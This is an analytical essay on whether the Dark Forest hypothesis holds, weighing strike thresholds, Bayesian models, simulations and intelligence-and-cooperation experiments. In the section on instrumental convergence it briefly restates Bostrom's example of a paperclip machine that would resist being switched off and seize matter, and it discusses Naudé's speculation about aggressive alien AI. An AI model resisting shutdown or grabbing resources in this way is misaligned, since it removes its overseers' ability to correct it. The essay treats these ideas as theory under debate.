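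Suppose instead that when both sides strike, chance decides whose weapon arrives first, and the side hit first is no safer than if it had waited. The threshold at q = 0.7 then rises from 0.30 to about 0.46, and striking is risk-dominant only above q = 0.62 instead of 0.45. If the weapons always crossed in flight, striking would never be the safer choice. The case for attacking therefore depends on what a neighbour may do in future, which is why Liu's technological explosion matters.

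Ou includes the technological explosion in the base threat, π. Let p be the chance that the other side is hostile now, and γ the chance that a civilization which isn't hostile now becomes a deadly threat before anyone can check. Then π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ). If p is 0.1 and γ is 0.3, π is 0.37. At q = 0.7 this is above the threshold of 0.30, so peace is no longer an equilibrium. But counting all of γ assumes that every civilization able to destroy its neighbour becomes willing to do it, which Ou acknowledges is an interpretation. Much of Liu's case depends on this assumption. If only half of those that gained the ability would use it, π would be about 0.24 and peace would again be an equilibrium.

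### How far fear spreads

The chain of suspicion seems to make all these thresholds irrelevant. If each side fears the other's fear, r should keep rising until it passes any threshold. A simple calculation appears to confirm this. Start with the base threat, and suppose that non-hostile civilizations strike out of fear with a probability equal to the current level of fear. The next level is then

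rₙ₊₁ = π + (1 − π)rₙ.

With π = 0.1, fear rises from 0.10 to 0.19, then 0.27, then 0.34. It passes 0.5 after six rounds and 0.9 after 21. Fear eventually approaches 1 for any base threat above zero.

*Dark Forest Theory* originally presented this as a result. Ou corrected it in September 2026 because the calculation tacitly equates the level of fear among civilizations with the share of non-hostile ones that attack. At a fear of 10 percent, a tenth of them attack, and at 1 percent, a hundredth do. The calculation therefore assumes that some civilizations are always willing to exterminate a neighbour even when they have little fear, which Liu's premises don't imply.

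The corrected version replaces rₙ with F(rₙ), the share of non-hostile civilizations whose threshold for striking is below the current level of fear:

rₙ₊₁ = π + (1 − π)F(rₙ).

If civilizations are alike, they all have the same threshold r*. At q = 0.7 the threshold is 0.30 and fear starts at 0.10. Non-hostile civilizations aren't afraid enough to shoot, so F is zero and fear stays at 0.10. Each can see that the others have reached the same conclusion. At q = 0.95 the threshold is 0.05, which the base threat already exceeds, and fear jumps to certainty in a single round. In both cases, a civilization that follows the regress through a thousand steps gets the same answer as one that takes a single step, so the regress doesn't decide the outcome.

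Differences between civilizations make this less reassuring. Suppose thresholds still average 0.30 but are spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.40. Fear stays at 0.10, because that is below even the lowest threshold. If thresholds are spread between 0.05 and 0.55, a few civilizations strike at the start, which raises fear enough that more strike, and fear climbs from 0.10 to 0.19, 0.35, 0.64 and then 1. Fear can also stop partway. If half of the non-hostile civilizations have a threshold of 0.05 and the other half have no usable weapons, it rises only to 0.55.

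So the chain of suspicion can turn a small danger into a general war, but only if some civilizations have thresholds low enough to start it. When M is large, a civilization has a low threshold only if its weapons almost never fail. Its neighbours would therefore learn more about how dangerous it is by finding out how good its weapons are than by thinking harder about what it thinks of them.

### The Dark Forest as a Bayesian game

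Kwan Hong Tan published another reconstruction, *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian Game*, in September 2026. In a Bayesian game, players don't know each other's aims, so they act on probabilities that they revise as evidence comes in. Dam reports that, under Tan's main condition for attacking, the civilization receiving a signal strikes first exactly when its estimate of the danger, μ, is at least C/D, a ratio fixed by the pair's circumstances.

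Ou's threshold can take the same form. Let C be the attacker's total loss from striking, (1 − q)qM + K, and let D be the expected loss from waiting when an attack is certain, qM. Then C/D is r*. Tan also considers an effective first strike necessary for the Dark Forest, which agrees with Ou's finding that restraint is risk-dominant when strikes usually fail. The two models, built separately, both make the attack depend on how well the weapon works, whereas Luo Ji's hunter fires at anything.

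Ou assumes that no message changes the probability that its sender is hostile, so a civilization's estimate never falls below π. In a Bayesian game, evidence can lower it. For example, if π is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.05, only striking is an equilibrium. But if the civilization observes something three times as likely to come from a peaceful neighbour as from a hostile one, its estimate drops to about 0.036, and peace becomes possible again. A friendly greeting wouldn't be enough, but the evidence can fall far short of proof. A premise that rules out *all* evidence is therefore much stronger than one that rules out only certainty.

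### What two-player models leave out

Ou's threshold for striking applies once both sides have found each other, but detection will often be one-sided. In the novel, the killers learn a star's position from a broadcast, and their victims know nothing about them. Suppose a civilization has found a neighbour that has only a one in five chance of ever finding it in return. At q = 0.7, even if every civilization attacked whatever it found, waiting would carry a 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 chance of death. Striking would carry a 0.21 chance, because a failed attack would reveal an attacker that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Mutual striking is then not an equilibrium, although it was risk-dominant when both sides had been found. At q = 0.95, peace becomes an equilibrium again, but striking remains risk-dominant.

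Unequal strength makes a strike more worthwhile. If the attacker's weapon almost never fails and the target can't yet hit back, the attacker loses only K by striking, and the threshold falls to about K/(qM), where q is now the chance that a strike by the target would succeed once it had grown. Suppose the loss from striking is a ten-thousandth of the loss from extinction, and the neighbour's future strikes would succeed seven times in ten. The stronger side should then attack if it sees more than about a one in 7,000 chance that the neighbour will one day attack it. Liu's argument is most convincing in this situation. An old civilization kills a young one while it still can, so the mutual fear in Schelling's example plays no part.

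When several civilizations have discovered the same planet, each may leave it to another to attack. Navarro and Pereau analyse this as a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants something done but would prefer someone else to do it. As the number of civilizations grows, each becomes less likely to attack, but the chance that at least one does approaches 1 − c/v, where c is what a civilization loses by attacking and v is what it gains from having the planet destroyed. If c is a tenth of v and there are many civilizations, the planet survives only about one time in ten. However, Navarro and Pereau assume that all the civilizations want the planet destroyed, which is the point in dispute. Other civilizations could also defend the victim or punish an attacker they had seen, and Tan deliberately leaves out such third parties.

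Ou's payoffs also include no penalty for killing a civilization that meant no harm. With a base threat of one in ten, nine in ten targets are not hostile. If a civilization regards destroying one of them as a tenth as bad as its own extinction, its threshold rises by 0.09, which is enough to make peace an equilibrium again at q = 0.95. At q = 0.7, restraint becomes risk-dominant once the civilization considers the killing at least 28 percent as bad as its own extinction. Liu's first axiom, read strictly, rules out any such trade-off, because sparing any number of others could not justify even the slightest extra risk to one's own survival.

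## Why might greater rationality make a civilization more ruthless?

Whether a strike is worthwhile depends on how well weapons work, how many civilizations are hostile and how much a civilization minds killing, not on intelligence. Intelligence is still central to Liu's hypothesis, because his hunters shoot as a result of reasoning correctly about their situation. The ruthlessness claim is that if two civilizations have the same aims and weapons, the one that reasons better will be more willing to destroy others.

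A comparison of more and less intelligent civilizations has to assume that both have the same weapons. A more intelligent civilization will probably build better weapons, and it would then need less reason to strike. That danger is real, but it comes from power rather than intelligence, because a less intelligent civilization that salvaged the same weapons would have the same reason to use them.

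The claim that ruthless civilizations exist is much weaker than the claim that greater rationality makes civilizations more ruthless. Suppose one civilization in ten attacks whatever it finds, and this share is the same at every level of rationality. The rest would have good reason to hide, even though greater rationality doesn't make civilizations more ruthless.

### What Liu says about morality

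Luo Ji treats all civilizations as identical, yet the trilogy's aliens differ. Milligan (2024), in *Is the universe really a 'dark forest' full of hostile aliens*, recounts that the Trisolaran who contacts Ye Wenjie is a pacifist who urges her not to reply. In a late scene summarized in LitCharts' *Five Years Later*, an alien voice asks Luo Ji, as he looks into his wife's eyes, whether this is love. So Luo Ji must mean that although aliens can have morals, those morals make no difference to how one civilization treats another.

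Ruthlessness in the novels is also tied more closely to danger than to intelligence. As Zhang describes the plot, the constant threat of destruction makes Trisolaris totalitarian. On Earth, people at one point stop putting survival first, and culture and technology flourish. That period ends when a single Trisolaran probe defeats the human fleet.

Outside the novels, Liu doesn't assert that the real universe is a dark forest. In his essay *The Worst of All Possible Universes* (2014), he calls science fiction a literature of possibilities and says the trilogy shows the worst of them. Wang, who interpreted for Liu in Germany in 2018, reports in *Sci-Fi Phenom Liu Cixin on Fame, Morality and the Future* that a bookseller asked Liu whether the trilogy was a game of the mind rather than his world view, and Liu said the word "game" was very accurate.

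He firmly rejects the idea that aliens must be good. In the postscript that Discover quotes, he finds it strange that people who have destroyed kindred civilizations on Earth expect "universal, noble, moral constraints" among the stars. The 2014 essay compares humanity's position to that of Canada's indigenous peoples before European colonists arrived. That history is a good reason to doubt that advanced technology makes a society kind, but it doesn't show that the colonists were brutal because they reasoned well.

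Liu comes closer to the ruthlessness claim when he talks about human beings. Zhang recounts that Liu once asked the historian Jiang Xiaoyuan to imagine that the two of them and the woman chairing the event were the last people alive, and that the men could survive only by eating her. Jiang said he would not do it. Liu called this irresponsible, because only inhumanity now would give humanity a chance to be reborn. He has similarly criticized his own character Cheng Xin for caring about her conscience and ignoring the consequences. In Liu's view, someone who thinks clearly about humanity's survival will sometimes do terrible things. But he stipulated that the men had no other way to survive, so Jiang could not propose one.

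### Thinking further about the other side's fear

One argument is that a better reasoner follows the chain of suspicion further, finds more reasons to be afraid, and is therefore more likely to attack.

When civilizations are alike, each one's decision depends on what it assumes at the start, and extra steps of reasoning don't change it. For example, if the threshold for striking is 0.30 and one stranger in ten is hostile, a civilization that first assumes the rest will hold back will wait, however far it reasons. If it first assumes the rest choose at random, it puts the danger at 0.55 and strikes, and further reasoning confirms that choice.

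Depth of reasoning does matter when civilizations have different thresholds for striking. With thresholds spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.55, the estimate of danger rises from 0.10 to 0.19 after one step of reasoning and 0.35 after two, so a civilization with a threshold of 0.30 strikes only if it takes the second step. That attack results from better reasoning only if the neighbours reason just as far. If they all stop at the base threat of 0.10, only a tenth of the non-hostile ones will strike and the true danger is 0.19, so the civilization that reasoned further attacks by mistake, when it would have done better to find out how its neighbours think.

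Carlsson and van Damme's argument about slightly inaccurate estimates also relies on long chains of reasoning, but these lead to attack when weapons are reliable and to restraint when they are not. A civilization that couldn't follow the argument might get either case wrong. *Dark Forest Theory* therefore attributes the outcome to the base threat and how likely a strike is to succeed, not to how many levels of reasoning a civilization performs.

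### Removing rivals as a means to other ends

A second argument, called instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on escalating fear. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The argument is that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a machine whose only final goal is to make paper clips. Even without a built-in desire to survive or dislike of people, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because there would then be fewer paper clips, and it would try to gain control of as much matter as it could.

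Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, applies this idea to extraterrestrial civilizations. He argues that we can't know their final goals, but any intelligent agent will try to preserve itself and gather resources. To explain why self-preservation would lead to killing, he adds premises about very old civilizations. One that can outlive its star has an enormous future to lose, and may treat a danger a million years away as we would treat one a century away. Its worst threats come from other civilizations, and weapons tend to become deadlier and harder to detect. Empathy evolved among members of the same species, so it probably won't extend to aliens. A civilization also can't rely on tit-for-tat, the strategy of answering cooperation with cooperation and attack with attack, because one misreading can start an endless exchange of strikes and each message may reveal where its sender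 lives. Lane concludes that in a dark forest, self-preservation becomes the objective of "destroying potentially dangerous competitors".

Lane's argument depends heavily on an early simplification. He reasons that a civilization's final goals are unlikely to affect us unless they expressly involve less advanced societies, and he then treats its instrumental goals as its only ones. But a civilization that wants other life to flourish has a final goal that does involve us, and killing us would defeat it. Such a civilization would value its own survival partly as a means of protecting others. Instrumental convergence makes it likely that the civilization will want to survive, but not that it will do anything to survive.

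Lane supports the case for decisive action with a 2001 remark by Dick Cheney, then the American vice president. He said that the government had to treat a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as a certainty. This is a poor model of better reasoning because it ignores how unlikely the threat is. Against a helpless neighbour, a careful calculation could also favour attacking, because the probability of a threat needed to justify an attack can fall to one in several thousand when the attack takes few resources and the target can't retaliate. Against an equal with weapons that work seven times in ten, following Cheney's rule would lead to a war that the calculation would avoid.

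Removing a rival also has drawbacks, and Lane takes these more seriously than the hunter in Liu's forest does. He doubts that advanced civilizations would fight over matter, since hauling it between stars would take more effort than making what they need at home. They would want information instead, which weighs almost nothing and is plentiful on an inhabited planet. Lane imagines a civilization's policy as a compromise between Defenders, who care most about survival, and Explorers, who care most about learning. Both would want to hide, and both would want to spy on a newly found planet before attacking it, the Defenders because an attacker that knows little about its target may get an unpleasant surprise.

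In the strategy he sketches, self-replicating probes travel at an average of one percent of light speed and spread through the Galaxy's disc in about five million years. Each probe watches the planets around it and sends more probes to the interesting ones. Those probes stay hidden and collect whatever is new, from biology to music, for as long as that is safe. A two-thousand-year study might seem brief to the civilization that ordered it. If the inhabitants become too advanced, the probes destroy them.

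Lane's aliens are patient, but I don't think their patience should comfort their neighbours, because they spare a planet only while it is useful and harmless. Still, in his account, wanting to survive doesn't automatically lead to killing on sight. A better planner sees more clearly how a rival might become dangerous, but it also sees more of what an attack would destroy or reveal, and more of the alternatives. One alternative Lane mentions is that a civilization could send a compressed copy of itself to another star and rebuild there, so that losing its home would no longer mean extinction. Whether better planning makes a civilization more ruthless therefore depends on the circumstances.

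Lane also argues that if just one civilization in the Galaxy believed in the dark forest, all the others would be living in one. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend as an explanation of why we haven't detected other civilizations, because they don't all have to reason alike. For the same reason, the argument doesn't support the claim that better reasoners are more ruthless.

### Artificial minds

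In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Naudé (2023) extends the argument to machines. He assumes that Earth's history is typical, so if artificial intelligence here will eventually improve itself far beyond human ability and spread through space, the same has probably happened elsewhere, and any advanced civilization we meet is likely to be artificial. He gives two reasons to expect it to be dangerous.

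Naudé first models contact between civilizations as a game. Earth can broadcast or stay silent, and a nearby civilization that hears a broadcast can reply, do nothing or strike. Replying and doing nothing each give it a payoff of zero. Striking destroys Earth and gives the attacker a positive payoff, the value of averting a future attack. In a companion game, the aliens know that if they hold back, Earth can gain by destroying them. Naudé concludes that striking is the dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the other side does. He compares the situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other.

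This conclusion follows directly from the game's assumptions that contact has no value, that attacks never fail and the attacker loses nothing by striking, and that nobody else is watching. Finding the best move under these assumptions takes very little intelligence, so the game gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to strike more readily than a fairly simple mind. The game also differs from the one Ou derives from Liu's premises, in which it is a mistake to strike a civilization that would have held back. If attacks sometimes fail and expose the attacker, attacking is a dominant strategy only in the most lopsided encounters.

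Naudé's other reason is what he calls the Galactic Colonization Imperative. Resources on any planet are finite, and a civilization that doesn't expand may lose its surroundings to one that does. He quotes Miller and Felton's argument that even a peaceful species should expect evolution to produce an imperialistic one somewhere, and so might colonize its neighbourhood in self-defence. This argument is also instrumental, but it is a reason to occupy territory, which doesn't require attacking anyone if the territory is empty. Earth would be in danger if the colonists thought we were in their way.

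He acknowledges that both reasons are weak. Citing work by Gale and colleagues, he notes that humans may be projecting their own fears. Evolution shaped us to see rivals as threats or as something to consume, but artificial minds have not gone through that process. They might prefer to collaborate or to avoid one another entirely. They might also have no need for other planets if they can explore by remote sensing and make what they want locally. A machine could still have instrumental reasons to survive, but how it would treat a neighbour is an open question.

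### Do the ruthless outlast the rest?

Old civilizations might be ruthless because of selection rather than reasoning. If civilizations vary in how readily they attack, and others destroy the trusting ones, those that remain will be ruthless. This argument holds only if encounters are common enough to kill many civilizations, readiness to attack improves the chance of surviving them, and the survivors keep this trait or pass it on.

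Milligan objects that we have no evidence of competition among civilizations, whereas Darwin had plenty of evidence that living things compete. He adds that real forests are noisy and that species in them evolve together, with flowers depending on birds and parasites on their hosts. I think he is right about the evidence. His comparison with forests is weaker, because species that depend on each other have usually lived side by side for a long time, and civilizations on different stars may never have met.

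Even if selection happens, it favours survival, and there are several ways to survive. A civilization that hides and never attacks avoids many of the encounters that kill trusting civilizations. Kent's version of selection, for example, favours quiet civilizations. A civilization that attacks every other one it finds takes a risk each time, because a failed attack may provoke retaliation and a successful one may alert someone else.

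Ou examines this with a standard model of selection, in which each strategy spreads in proportion to how well it does. Hiding spreads from any starting point as long as it is the fitter choice. Striking takes over only if its initial share is above the level at which peace breaks down, and otherwise dies out, so a few ruthless newcomers among peaceful neighbours would not take over the Galaxy. That level is about 22 percent of non-hostile civilizations when weapons work seven times in ten. The model assumes that both sides have found each other. When Ou simulated selection in a world where detection was usually one-sided, striking died out under the same odds, because most victims had never found their attackers and killing them removed little danger.

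Even if selection did favour civilizations that kill others, that would be poor evidence that rationality makes a civilization more ruthless. Old civilizations would tend to be dangerous, and they may also be clever, but neither trait would have caused the other. Selection would favour a species that attacked by instinct just as much as one that attacked because of game theory.

### Two ways of being more rational

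In this debate, a "more rational" civilization may be one that calculates better from fixed beliefs about who is out there, what they want and what weapons can do, or one whose beliefs are more accurate. These two abilities usually improve together, but they have different effects.

The claim that greater rationality makes a civilization more ruthless treats rationality as calculation from given premises, so the better mind is the one that accepts where they lead. Luo Ji derives his theory from Ye Wenjie's axioms without learning anything new about a real alien society. Naudé's superintelligence chooses its best move from a table of payoffs, and Liu fixes the facts of his cannibalism example in advance.

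Within a fixed picture, however, better calculation only brings a civilization closer to the correct answer. This makes it more ruthless if it had been holding back by mistake, and less ruthless if it had been about to attack by mistake. Ou's correction to the chain of suspicion is an example. In the original formula, fear always rises to certainty, so a civilization that trusted it and attacked whenever fear passed 0.30 would have attacked a neighbour even if the correct level of fear was only 0.10. Checking the mathematics would have made it more peaceful, without any new facts about the neighbour.

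More accurate beliefs can also change the decision in either direction. Suppose a civilization believes that its weapons work 95% of the time. The threshold is then 0.05, below a base threat of 0.10, so it should strike. If it learns that they work only 60% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.40 and mutual restraint becomes possible. Another civilization might begin with the lower figure, learn that the higher one is correct and conclude that it has to attack. Accuracy favours restraint in general only if the facts tend to favour it, and Liu's axioms can't determine what the facts are.

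### The orthogonality thesis

Better reasoning might also change what a civilization wants. Milligan finds that much Soviet-era writing about space held that advanced societies would necessarily have progressed beyond conflict and would greet us as comrades. Liu's essay similarly describes the aliens of twentieth-century Chinese science fiction as patient mentors to a lost humanity. Ye Wenjie makes the same assumption when she invites the Trisolarans to Earth, but as City Journal puts it, she has "zero evidence" that technologically superior aliens are morally superior too.

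Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding out what is true and choosing means to an end. A mind with a great deal of this skill could use it to cure diseases, collect stamps or exterminate its neighbours. Learning more physics would help it do these things, but wouldn't by itself determine which of them it wants to do.

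If the thesis is right, we can't infer from a civilization's intelligence that it is kind or that it is cruel. A defender of Liu can reply that nobody in the trilogy needs to be cruel, since Luo Ji says that the Trisolaran invasion has nothing to do with good or evil. That is a fair answer, but the case for ruthlessness then rests entirely on the instrumental argument, which depends on what the attacker would give up or risk by attacking and on whether it cares about anyone else.

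Under the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence can be combined with almost any goals, but some combinations may be more common than others. Building a civilization may require habits of cooperation that tend to extend to strangers, or a history of conquest that discourages cooperation with them. Some philosophers also reject the thesis. If, as Kant believed, any sufficiently rational being would recognize moral truths and feel moved by them, then great intelligence would tend to make a civilization morally better.

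Wang reports that Liu, disagreeing with Kant, calls the idea of an eternal moral law an illusion and says that morality changes with the natural, technological and social environment. This view counts against the comradely aliens of Soviet fiction, but it is also a problem for Luo Ji's argument. If morality depends on the environment, civilizations will all be ruthless only if they all face the same environment and it rewards ruthlessness, and the Dark Forest hypothesis was supposed to establish that this is the case.

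Two civilizations that reason equally well from the same information can therefore reach different decisions. If one cares only about its own survival and the other also objects to killing the harmless, the first may be right to attack a neighbour that the second is right to spare.

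## Do better reasoners strike more often in simulations and experiments?

Testing whether better reasoning makes a civilization more ruthless requires changing how well it reasons while keeping its aims and weapons the same. Programmers can do this with simulated civilizations, and experimenters can compare how people with higher and lower intelligence test scores play the same game. So far, neither simulations nor experiments have shown that better reasoners generally attack more. Both suggest that a good reasoner's behaviour depends heavily on what it believes about the other side's reasoning.

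### Civilizations that model their neighbours

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) built a simulation to examine Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's argument that fear could lead civilizations to attack first. Each of the two civilizations has a technology level that rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens out. More technology lets a civilization see and attack over a greater distance. On its turn, a civilization can attack, make itself harder to see, or do nothing. An attack lands at once, always destroying a weaker target within range and never a stronger one.

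A civilization that dies gets a payoff of −1. Kuusela and Roy vary the payoff for attacking, which they regard as mostly a moral penalty because they expect the material cost of a weapon to be negligible by comparison.

A civilization's depth of reasoning depends on what it assumes about its neighbour. At level 0 it acts at random. At level 1 it plans ahead, but assumes its neighbour is at level 0. At level 2 it assumes its neighbour is at level 1, and so has to work out what that neighbour believes and wants.

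The most useful experiment concerns a strong civilization whose weaker neighbour may soon overtake it, which is close to the situation where Liu's argument is most convincing. The table shows how the strong civilization behaves.

| Payoff for attacking | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for both sides | Always attacks | Always attacks |
| −0.1 for both sides | Attacks more often the surer it is of being overtaken | Never attacks |
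| −0.1, but each side thinks the other's is equally likely to be 0 | Not run | Attacks up to about 23% of the time |

When a strong civilization loses nothing by attacking, depth of reasoning makes no difference, because even the slightest chance of being overtaken is enough reason to attack.

When killing is a tenth as bad as dying, the civilization that reasons more deeply is the peaceful one. The level 1 civilization expects its neighbour to act at random, so it expects a neighbour with superior weapons to use them sooner or later. The level 2 civilization considers what its neighbour would gain by attacking. Once the neighbour has pulled ahead, the level 2 civilization can no longer threaten it, so the neighbour would have a moral reason not to attack and nothing to gain by attacking. The level 2 civilization therefore concludes that it is safe and does not attack, however sure it is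 of being overtaken.

That conclusion depends on each civilization knowing that the other also minds killing. In the last experiment, each thinks there is an even chance that the other doesn't, and some attacks reappear. Nearly all of them occur when the strong civilization puts its chance of being overtaken above three in four. The rates have margins of error of nearly 25 percentage points either way. The weak civilization now hides 30 to 50 percent of the time, whereas it almost never hid when it knew the other side's values.

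Despite the paper's title, these experiments don't show that deeper reasoners attack more. Level 2 civilizations became more dangerous when they were unsure of their neighbour's values, but Kuusela and Roy tested that doubt only at level 2. Showing that deeper reasoning adds to the danger would require a comparison with level 1 civilizations in the same doubt. The doubt should not change how a level 1 civilization behaves, because it thinks its neighbour acts at random whatever the neighbour's values, and it already attacked without the doubt when it was fairly sure of being overtaken. Two levels are also too few to establish a trend, because a level 3 civilization might find a reason to attack that level 2 missed.

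Kuusela and Roy also report that selfish civilizations "always create a war-like universe". In longer runs, they found very few attacks when attacking had any negative payoff. When the payoff was positive, attacks made up about half of all actions. A destroyed civilization starts again from age zero, and typically the stronger one attacked it on every turn while the victim had nothing within reach, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all encounters end in war. At a payoff of exactly zero, the stronger civilization attacked on about half its turns, roughly at random, because its victim was by then so weak that another attack made no difference within the attacker's planning horizon.

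The warlike universe therefore depends on attacks that lose the attacker nothing and always succeed against a weaker target. The model also has no delays, no messages and no third civilization, and each side knows where the other is. Dam finds that ten of sixteen treatments of the decision to strike also assume a fixed set of players. The simulation can still show that, under the same conditions, thinking one step further about a neighbour can remove a reason to attack it.

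### Selection without reasoning

*Dark Forest Theory* includes two simulations with more civilizations and slower weapons. In one, the civilizations don't reason. A hundred of them are placed at random, and each inherits two traits, which determine whether it broadcasts and whether it strikes whatever it detects. A tenth are hostile and strike regardless of these traits. Light and weapons take time to travel between civilizations. Seven strikes in ten succeed, a failed strike provokes one in return, and any strike may reveal the attacker to everyone else. When a civilization dies, the offspring of a survivor replaces it, and survivors with more peaceful contacts are more likely to be chosen as the parent.

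Ou ran this simulation twelve times, for 3,000 steps each. The share of civilizations that broadcast fell from 70 percent to at most 5 percent in every run, and the share of non-hostile ones that struck fell to at most 2 percent. Striking would have been risk-dominant if two civilizations had found each other, but most victims had never noticed their attackers, so killing them was rarely worth the risk.

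Striking survived only when Ou made the world much harsher: three in ten civilizations were hostile, strikes worked 95 percent of the time, and no one could witness them. Even then, strikers ended up as 15 to 85 percent of the non-hostile civilizations in eleven of twelve runs, and they were a majority in only four. With no hostile civilizations and enough to gain from contact, most civilizations kept broadcasting.

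This simulation tests whether ruthless civilizations outlast the others, and under the standard settings they don't. But it assumes that newcomers copy the habits of survivors, which would make much more sense if old civilizations founded new ones than if each arose independently on its own planet.

### Reasoning civilizations that can grow

In Ou's other simulation, civilizations arise independently, start small and grow by using resources they share with their neighbours. Occasionally a civilization's capability jumps fivefold, to represent the technological explosion. A strike is more likely to succeed the more capable the attacker is relative to its target. Each civilization watches the others it has found and estimates how often a found civilization dies in a strike. It decides whether to hide or strike using the formulas for those choices, which Ou extended to cover one-sided detection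 and unequal strength.

These civilizations also learn to keep quiet. Among those that have lived for 100 steps, a median of 10 percent broadcast. But here the non-hostile civilizations do strike, attacking 68 percent of those they find that are at least five times smaller than themselves, 60 percent of those two to five times smaller, only 1 percent of their peers, and none that are larger. Newcomers start out believing that broadcasting is safe. Most die before they find anyone, and only 13 percent live for 100 steps.

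The outcome looks much like Liu's forest and can arise without hostile civilizations, but only under particular settings, as the table shows. Each figure is the median share of discovered civilizations that a non-hostile civilization strikes.

| Change to the settings | Share struck |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| No hostile civilizations | 37% |
| No sudden jumps in capability | 18% |
| Beliefs stay at their starting value | 14% |
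| Each strike has a 60% chance of exposing the attacker to everyone | 14% |
| A strike costs 0.05 of the loss from extinction instead of 0.0005 | 1% |
| No growth, and equal capabilities | 0% |

Reasoning alone does not seem to make civilizations ruthless, even though, of the two simulations, they strike in the one where they reason. In the last row, civilizations reason in the same way but cannot grow. None of them strikes first, 87 percent of newcomers survive, and about 160 civilizations are alive at a time instead of about 20. The killing comes from inequality, because a stronger attacker has little to fear from retaliation.

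The attacker then has little to lose beyond the cost of the strike itself. At a cost of 0.0005, attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the small neighbour will one day destroy the attacker is above about one in 2,000. At a cost of 0.05, the chance must be above one in 20. Ou's civilizations initially believe that about one in 200 civilizations that are found dies in a strike. By that estimate, a small neighbour can be worth killing at the lower cost but not at the higher one. Raising the cost probably also reduces strikes through learning, because civilizations that see fewer strikes have less reason to become afraid.

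Ou chose the figure of 0.0005 and says the result depends on it. Nobody knows the real figure. A defender of Liu could reply that 0.0005 is too high, since any amount of fuel and metal is trivial compared with extinction. That is a reasonable reply for a civilization that puts survival above everything, but the danger of being seen matters just as much to such a civilization, because exposure puts its own survival at risk. In the simulation, that danger cuts striking by more than half.

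All these civilizations use the same formulas, so the simulation can't compare good reasoners with bad ones. It does show that civilizations that learn strike more often than those that don't, 36 percent against 14 percent. This gives some support to the view that better information can make a civilization more dangerous. The learners' fear is accurate, but removing every hostile civilization changes almost nothing, so the danger must come largely from others that reason just as they do.

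### Intelligence and cooperation in people

Laboratory experiments can compare better and worse reasoners directly, though only human ones and for small stakes. In the main study, *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016, published in a journal in 2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos recruited 792 people, mostly for games in which they had sorted participants by intelligence or personality. To compare intelligence levels, they gave university students a Raven test, which measures reasoning with visual patterns. The students came back two days later to play against others with similar scores. The researchers didn't tell the students how the groups had been formed.

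One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Each player then got a new partner.

Both groups began by cooperating about equally often. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40 percent in the lower-scoring group. Much of the gap arose because lower-scoring players were more likely to defect just after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 extra points but lost them a partnership worth far more.

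Higher scorers weren't simply nicer. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups were equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or felt good. When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to 50 percent, so that matches lasted two rounds on average, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one higher-scoring session where it rose.

The payoffs help to explain this. Suppose that some players always defect and the rest cooperate until their partner defects. With a 75 percent chance of another round, it pays to be one of the cooperators if more than 16 percent of the others are. With a 50 percent chance, it takes more than 38 percent. Proto and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using by the end:

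| Chance of another round | Group | Always defect | Cooperate conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Higher-scoring | 4% | 87% |
| 75% | Lower-scoring | 44% | 53% |
| 50% | Higher-scoring | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | Lower-scoring | 77% | 23% |

The remainder cooperated unconditionally. In the longer matches, 44 percent of the lower-scoring group were defecting, although conditional cooperation would have earned them about a quarter more. In the shorter matches, the higher-scoring group had settled almost exactly where defection and conditional cooperation earned the same. Better reasoners came closer to whatever earned the most, which was only sometimes cooperation.

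That fits the view that better calculation corrects mistakes in either direction. But the study has a weakness as evidence about civilizations, because its cooperation developed through quick feedback and second chances. A player who trusted the wrong person lost a few points and played again within seconds, while a civilization that makes the same mistake may be destroyed.

The first round with a new partner more closely resembles a meeting between civilizations, because the players have no history with each other. Intelligence seems to make little difference in that round. In a follow-up study, *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) found that groups of mixed ability cooperated more overall than groups separated by score. Lower scorers did better in mixed groups, while higher scorers did worse. A later replication, *Intelligence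 and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner’s dilemma games*, had a 99 percent chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. It reproduced all the findings, including that intelligence did not predict whether people cooperated in the first round.

The 2016 study also included a stag hunt, which has the same structure as the game between two civilizations that have located each other. Mutual trust earned each player 48, the safe choice always earned 25, and trusting someone who played safe earned nothing. If the other player was equally likely to trust or play safe, the safe choice had a slightly higher expected payoff, 25 against 24, which made it marginally risk-dominant. Both groups still soon settled on mutual trust and stayed there, with no significant difference between them. People can evidently reach the peaceful equilibrium even when caution has this slight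 advantage, at least when they can recover from misplaced trust a few times.

### Knowing that the other side is less able

In those experiments, people didn't know how clever their partners were. A civilization that finds another might have a fair idea, if only from its technology. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) had 100 people in Germany play the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with a 75 percent chance of another round. Only some of them saw their own Raven score and their partner's approximate score on the screen.

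The information made people less cooperative. Early in the sessions, those who had it were about 15 percentage points less likely to open a match by cooperating. The change was clearest among players who could see that they had outscored their partner. Their odds of opening with cooperation fell by almost 80 percent, or about 12 percentage points in probability. The effect grew with the gap in scores. The evidence on the lower scorers was mixed. They changed their opening moves less, and lost points because their partners now defected more often.

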